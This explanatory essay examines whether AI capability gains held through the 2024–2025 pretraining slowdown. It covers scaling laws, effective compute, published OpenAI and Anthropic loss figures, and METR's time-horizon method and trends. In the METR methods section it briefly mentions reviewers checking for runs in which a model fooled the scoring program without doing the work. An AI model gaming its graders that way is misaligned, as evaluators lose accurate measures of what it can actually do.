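# Did AI capability trends hold through the 2024–2025 pretraining slowdown, and what follows for compute-based takeoff models?

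## What is the puzzle about AI progress in 2024 and 2025?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that its behaviour depends on. For several years developers improved these models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. In late 2024 news outlets began reporting that some very large training runs at the leading companies had improved on earlier models by less than the companies had hoped. Yet scores on broad measures of AI ability kept rising, some of them faster than before. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from the growth of computing power has to explain both trends.

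### The two stages of training

Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large body of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

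Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Since 2024, much of it has been reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs, such as code that passes its tests. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

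Post-training builds on pretraining. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, lets it apply the knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and describes the other techniques as mostly ways to use the intelligence that pretraining produces. Both are practitioners' rules of thumb, but if they are right, it is hard to credit a gain to one stage alone, because the same reinforcement learning may yield more on a better pretrained model.

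### Loss and scaling laws

Developers track pretraining with the loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token in text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average is about 0.77. More than half of the total comes from the second token, which the model predicted least well. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall to about 0.54.

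The same figures explain why Pachocki can call a pretrained model a compressor. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with a probability of one half and two bits for a token with a probability of one quarter, so a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a model's loss also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so two losses are comparable only when developers measure them on the same text in the same way.

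A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found loss fell smoothly as a power law. With the best split of a compute budget between model size and data, loss was proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05.

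That exponent is small, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.00 would reach 1.78 after the first tenfold increase, 1.59 after the second and 1.42 after the third. Each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Later formulas add a floor. The version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, is

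L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, α is the exponent, A is a constant and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Some floor has to exist, because no predictor can know for certain what a person will write next. The same work treats the formula as a local empirical model, a curve that fits the range where people have tested it, and the exponent changes from one setting to another. The value of 0.05 comes from models far smaller than those of 2024, so the sums above show the shape of the curve and are no guide to any particular run.

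Scaling laws predict a model's loss, so forecasting which tasks it will be able to do requires a second link, from loss to performance. The evidence for this link is weaker. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* relies on a 2023 study by David Owen, who found that the loss predicted by scaling laws adequately explained performance on most of the tasks he examined, and that average performance across many tasks improved especially smoothly.

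A large pretraining run can disappoint in two ways. Its loss can be higher than the scaling law predicted, which would mean that the law no longer held or that something had gone wrong in the run. Or its loss can match the law's prediction, but the model's small improvement at predicting text may not add enough useful ability to justify the cost. People who talk about a pretraining "wall" often don't distinguish between the two.

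### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

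Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it works on a task. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer takes roughly a hundred times as much inference compute as writing the answer alone. Developers can therefore greatly increase inference compute without changing the size of the pretraining run.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured it for pretraining but not post-training. They collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same few bodies of text, and fitted a scaling law in which model size and data each count for more as the years pass. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which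 is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (about 1.8 to 5).

*The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at a similar figure by a different method. It starts from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, uses open models to set aside the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves an estimated efficiency gain of about 3 times a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. With the round figures above, it grows each year by

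5 (training compute) × 3 (algorithmic progress) = 15 times.

A fifteenfold rise in a year would cut the loss by about 13% under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, compared with about 8% from the extra training compute alone.

The 5 in that sum is much more certain than the 3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, surveys published estimates of the yearly gain in pretraining, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times. The piece's own best guess, which also counts post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The uncertainty is largely due to missing data, since companies often do not publish how much compute a model took, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to measure a long-term trend.

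The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) count against this. Moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved 6.3 times the compute in a small training run and 26 times in a run thirty times larger. The paper estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues' rate. The annual rates are closer, at about 2.3 and 2.7 times. The dependence on scale matters more for forecasting, because some of what counts as better algorithms would not have appeared without more compute. Much of the rest may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, according to the newsletter piece.

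### Takeoff and the case for compute

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of work to exceeding people at nearly all of it. Some forecasters predict its timing from compute because they consider compute the most important driver of AI progress so far, and they suspect that finding better algorithms also depends on larger experiments and faster hardware. Forecasters can also project compute from spending and chip production, then use scaling laws to estimate performance. Compute-based takeoff models put this reasoning into equations, usually with effective compute determining how much work AI can do.

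### The puzzle

If compute improves AI capabilities by lowering pretraining loss, capabilities should barely improve when the loss barely falls. OpenAI's models improved more than this would predict from 2022 to the end of 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year in that period, before a much steeper fall began in early 2026.

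AI capabilities improved faster on aggregate measures instead of slowing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that the time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the frontier's gain at 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

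Training compute does not obviously fill the gap. The fivefold yearly growth is an average since 2020, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter piece, capabilities improved in the most recent year it covers without much growth in training compute.

Three readings of this record are possible, and they can overlap.

**Pretraining may never have mattered as much as forecasters thought.** Models grew larger between 2020 and 2023, but their data, post-training and tools also improved. Forecasters who focused on the size of the pretraining run may have chosen the wrong variable because it was the most visible one. If so, a pause in pretraining took away little. This explanation would gain support if models with nearly equal pretraining losses already differed widely in ability before 2024.

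**Other inputs replaced pretraining for a time.** On this reading, pretraining did matter, but developers found something else to scale when it stalled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from larger models and more data. Reinforcement learning took up a small share of compute at first, so developers could scale it up very quickly, but only until it used about as much compute as pretraining. After that, it could grow no faster than the total compute budget. The speed-up should therefore begin when reasoning models arrive and fade unless pretraining recovers or another input takes over.

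**The scores may be misleading.** Ability may have risen more slowly than the measures suggest, because developers trained models on similar tasks. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four aggregate measures, including the ECI and the time horizon. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not targeted that setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change confidently. If training did inflate the scores, progress should look slower on work that is hard to check automatically, and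 the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon would be weak evidence of a real speed-up, since both could have the same bias.

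## How much did pretraining slow in 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model with a clearly lower loss, which OpenAI dropped from its API within five months. Anthropic's loss fell by about a tenth between early 2023 and early 2025 and kept falling afterwards, with one pause of about eight months. Neither company published these figures until late 2026, so people arguing about a pretraining "wall" at the time had to rely on leaks, public remarks and their own impressions of new models.

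### The reports of 2024 and 2025

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some staff who had tried it thought it was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported, citing sources, that a coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted. In the same week, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports on X that there was no wall.

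Sutskever gave his reason a month later, in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He argued that pretraining "as we know it" would end because computing power keeps growing while the supply of human writing does not. His argument relies on scaling laws, under which a developer gets the best return from a larger compute budget by enlarging the model and the dataset together. Once the text runs out, the developer has to repeat it, generate more by machine, or spend the compute on something other than pretraining.

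OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it the company's largest model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pinpoint. Altman warned that the model was giant and expensive and would not top the benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models beat it on mathematics and science tests. Many people took the release as proof that scaling had stopped working.

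GPT-5 followed in August 2025. A month later, Epoch AI estimated that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier numbered model had used far more than the one before. OpenAI had not published either figure. Epoch AI argued that reinforcement learning then gave more improvement for the money, and that OpenAI scaled it up on a smaller pretrained model because doing so on a larger one would have taken too long. It expected the dip to be temporary.

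None of these accounts included a loss figure. The Orion leak was about how useful a model seemed, Sutskever made a forecast about data, and Epoch AI estimated the size of a training run. Even if they were all accurate, a reader in 2025 could not tell from them whether pretrained models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits tied to pretraining loss. He acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood. The figures measure loss on a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of training. For a reasoning model, the figure is the loss of its underlying pretrained model.

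The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 values below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short digest of the announcement. The values for the later models appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet.

| OpenAI model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
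| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-4o's loss was less than 1% below GPT-4's after fourteen months, and o3, a far more capable reasoning model released in April 2025, had a loss of 0.902. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for the rest of 2025, with GPT-5.2's loss still close to GPT-4's almost three years later and improvement resuming with GPT-5.3. He also points out that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which was released in 2026. OpenAI had therefore reached a loss of about 0.88 in February 2025, and the models it released during the rest of that year predicted text less well.

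In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, joined at a break in February 2026. They excluded the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.156 a year after the break, 7.1 times the earlier rate of 0.022. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. Thirteen models is a small sample for fitting a trend with a break, and the steep part covers less than a year.

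The slope of 0.022 a year makes the decline in loss during the flat stretch look more gradual than it was. A line with that slope drops by about 0.07 over the period, which covers just over three years before the break. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, at the start of the period. After that, there was little improvement apart from GPT-4.5.

METR plotted loss against each model's release date, but pretraining ends well before release. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the lag. In August 2026, the company already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost equal to the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by December. If OpenAI's released models began improving faster in February 2026, the runs behind them must have started in 2025, and the slowdown in training ended some months earlier than the chart suggests.

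Models can improve in other ways while their loss stays flat. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss, but OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for it, compared with $30 for GPT-4 at its release. Price is an imperfect guide to cost, but a gap that wide suggests that OpenAI had improved its methods and used the gain to build a much cheaper model with the same loss.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki twelve days later with Anthropic's own losses. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 lists the values:

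| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that does not mean Claude predicts text three times as well, because each company uses its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Different units alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, if tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.225 per character.

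Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out in the same month, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Between those dates, Anthropic's loss fell by 11%, while OpenAI's fell by less than 4%, even with its largest model as the end point. The comparison is rough because percentages correct for the different units but not for the different test text. The gap is still wide, and it is wider if GPT-5.2 is the end point for OpenAI.

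Anthropic did have a flat stretch from June 2024 to February 2025, when three models in a row, including the October 2024 update commonly called Claude 3.6, had a loss of 0.279. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic pretrained one model and improved its post-training twice. During this stretch, Bloomberg reported trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released. The pause was short, and Anthropic's loss fell to about 0.267 by mid-2025 and 0.250 by April 2026. The mid-2025 figure is inferred from 机器之心, which compares the fall over the preceding year with the 0.012 drop from Fable 5.2 to the November internal model.

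Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but its rate of decline only roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, then at a yearly rate of about 0.043 from April to November 2026, counting the internal model. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found the speed-up less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR said part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Of the two, only OpenAI had a long plateau, whereas a field-wide limit, such as a shortage of human text, should have slowed both companies.

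### Could the flat stretch be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible, because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text. He also passes on a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about 200,000.

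O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that vocabulary size alone can change a model's loss, since loss is an average per token. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.91 on 1,000 tokens of code, for a total of 910. A larger vocabulary contains longer pieces, so a new tokenizer might split the same code into 950 tokens. If the model predicts the code as a whole exactly as well as before, the total is still 910, but the average rises to 0.958, making the model look worse.

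An uncorrected change of tokenizer would make GPT-4o and later models look worse relative to GPT-4, so the true slowdown would be milder than the chart suggests. Even 5% fewer tokens would hide a gain of almost 0.05 in loss, more than the published gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. But the change can affect only comparisons between models from before and after it. OpenAI kept o200k for its 2025 models, so the tokenizer does not explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

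The small size of the test set is probably not as big a problem as it sounds. Every model read the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the losses together and leave most of the differences alone. The choice of OpenAI's own codebase matters more. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull choices that still bring gains in pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, their loss on its codebase would fall further than their loss on ordinary prose, and the bend in the curve would exaggerate the general improvement. The same bias would make GPT-4.5 look worse, since its admirers praised its writing and general knowledge.

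Changes in the training recipe can also move the figure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, including changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls at the end of training. He is worried about companies trying to evade a limit on loss. Nobody had that motive before November 2026, but a company can change its learning-rate schedule for ordinary reasons and shift the curve by accident.

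Anthropic's figures partly resolve Ord's doubt. They come from different models and text but also fall faster in 2026, so a quirk of OpenAI's test set cannot be the whole explanation for the bend. It could still partly explain why OpenAI's bend is so much sharper.

### Fewer large runs, lower returns or failed runs

A company's pretraining loss can stop improving because the company has stopped trying much larger runs, because it tried them and made mistakes, or because larger runs bring smaller gains than they used to. The cause matters to forecasters because a company can return to larger runs or fix its mistakes, but more compute will not help much if returns have fallen.

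There is good evidence that companies attempted fewer large runs. o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss to three decimals, and the three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss as one another. Separate runs do not produce identical losses, so these models almost certainly reused or barely altered an existing pretrained model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 fits this pattern. GPT-4.5 does too, because it was expensive to run for every customer on early 2025 hardware, and reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought larger gains on the tests that buyers looked at.

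But a company that keeps its runs the same size should still see its loss fall, because its methods improve. Researchers estimate that efficiency triples each year, so effective compute should have grown nearly sixfold in the nineteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. With the exponent from the 2020 scaling-law paper, that growth should have brought the loss from 0.904 to about 0.83, but it stayed near 0.90. Either OpenAI used its better methods to make cheaper models, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o, or it could not get them to work in a full-scale run.

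Whether returns fell is harder to tell, because GPT-4.5 is the only clear test and the answer depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.81, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. If the floor for this code is 0.6, the same exponent predicts 0.876, which matches GPT-4.5's result.

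The models of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the "on schedule" account. GPT-4.5's loss was 3.7% lower than GPT-4's. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes 4.7 reductions of that size. If each one requires ten times the compute, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed about 50,000 times as much as GPT-4, and more if the loss has a floor. Training compute that grew fivefold a year from March 2023 would have reached only about 370 times GPT-4's. On these figures, OpenAI got much more out of its compute in 2026 than it did with GPT-4.5, so the poor return on that model was not permanent.

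This calculation compares GPT-4 with later models that use a different tokenizer. If GPT-4's loss is restated as 0.958, as in the example with 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5 improves on it by about 8.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra is then only 2.6 such steps from GPT-4 and needs about 380 times its compute, almost exactly what fivefold yearly growth provides. In that case all three models lie on one ordinary scaling curve, and returns never fell. The published losses cannot show whether returns fell, because a 5% difference in token counts reverses the answer.

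The case for failed runs comes mostly from people who watched OpenAI closely. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of METR's bend. gw writes that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, and GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, which leaves room for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its backlog of ordinary research, and then used the compute it had accumulated. gw offers this as the hypothesis that others have to beat, not as established fact, and faults METR for leaving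 it out.

The arithmetic fits gw's account. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.761 takes about 36 times the effective compute. Two years of better methods, at three times a year, supply a factor of 9, and a run four times larger supplies the rest, so the drop doesn't require anything unusual to have happened in 2026. The backlog of better methods also explains why OpenAI's loss stayed flat when better methods alone should have lowered it, and why Anthropic, which kept producing better pretrained models, had a smaller bend in its trend.

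The supporting testimony is weaker. Brockman was describing his own company's product, and the "common knowledge" about failed runs at OpenAI is industry reporting and rumour. GPT-4.5 is also some evidence against the claim, since OpenAI completed that scale-up and got a lower loss from it. But in a video OpenAI released in April 2025, team members said the project had taken about two years, that they had started the run with some problems unsolved, and that they had traced a string of failures to a bug in a standard software library. These difficulties gave OpenAI a reason to put off another run that large, so failed execution may itself have led to fewer large runs there.

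Raschka goes further than gw and holds that pretraining never plateaued but was merely boring, so reinforcement learning and tools got the attention. This has held up well as a claim about the technique, since Anthropic's loss fell through most of the period and OpenAI's fell fast once the company returned to pretraining. But it is wrong about the pretrained models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 again the exception. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That chart would help show whether progress slowed because labs did fewer large runs or because returns fell, more than further argument would.

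According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and in many cases far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore used less than five times the compute of a model from early 2023, though Anthropic's models still reached lower loss. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in ability.

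## Did the time-horizon trend hold or speed up?

The trend held, and it probably sped up during 2024. From 2019 to early 2025, the length of software task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is a little over four months. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3, yet METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and two hours for o3. The faster growth still appears after nearly all the corrections that critics and METR's staff have tried. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, especially for those released in 2026.

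### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR chose human time because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together a long sequence of actions than with any single step (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

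Most of the published figures come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are short tasks that METR wrote for the purpose, and 5 are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail.

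METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings. METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

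The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, describes the procedure. Staff connect the model to a scaffold (or harness) and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. They run the model six independent times on each task in the main suite, though many older estimates use about eight runs. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model fooled the scoring program without doing the work. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

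Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the results. The formula for one model is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

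Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 2 hours and β = 1. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. It is 67% on a one-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the curve would be flatter, and the 80% horizon would drop to 12 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a curve about that flat, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

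Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks thus counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and runs many times, recomputes the horizon each time and takes the range that covers 95% of the results.

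A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. A 50% horizon describes success across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

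Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the uncertainty in a horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks there are near that length.

### From seven months to four

METR's series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached just under an hour in February 2025. That is almost eleven doublings in six years, or one every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025. They added that growth might have been faster since 2024, but the evidence came from only a handful of models.

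The evidence was mixed for most of 2025. In August, just after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before, but the best model's horizon was little more than two hours, and he had thought eight hours possible by then if developers successfully scaled up reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa reported in a METR (2026) piece on the measure's limitations that horizons had grown roughly sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or about one doubling every three and a half months.

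A week later, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite and published doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models in the trend | Old suite (1.0) | New suite (1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for models before 2023 |
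| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds a doubling time of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The new task suite shows faster growth partly because it lowered the time-horizon estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. Estimates for the two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Part of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days therefore reflects a change of tasks. But the old suite also gives a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, far below its long-run figure, so the speed-up does not depend on the new tasks.

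In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to a fifth and those of earlier models by less. The table below gives corrected values for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier rows are METR's January estimates on the new suite, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be slightly too high.

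| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
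| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Even forecasters who knew the data well underestimated progress in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains that in January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, reached 12 hours, though Cotra does not take the exact number literally.

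METR extended its suite again in November 2026 and published the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. The doubling time is about 110 days, almost the same as on the old suite for models since 2024, so on this evidence the faster pace lasted through most of 2026.

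Small differences in doubling time make large differences in yearly growth. The yearly multiple is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or 3.3 times a year, while four months gives 2^3, or 8 times. The November rate gives about 10 times, and the new suite's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives about 17 times.

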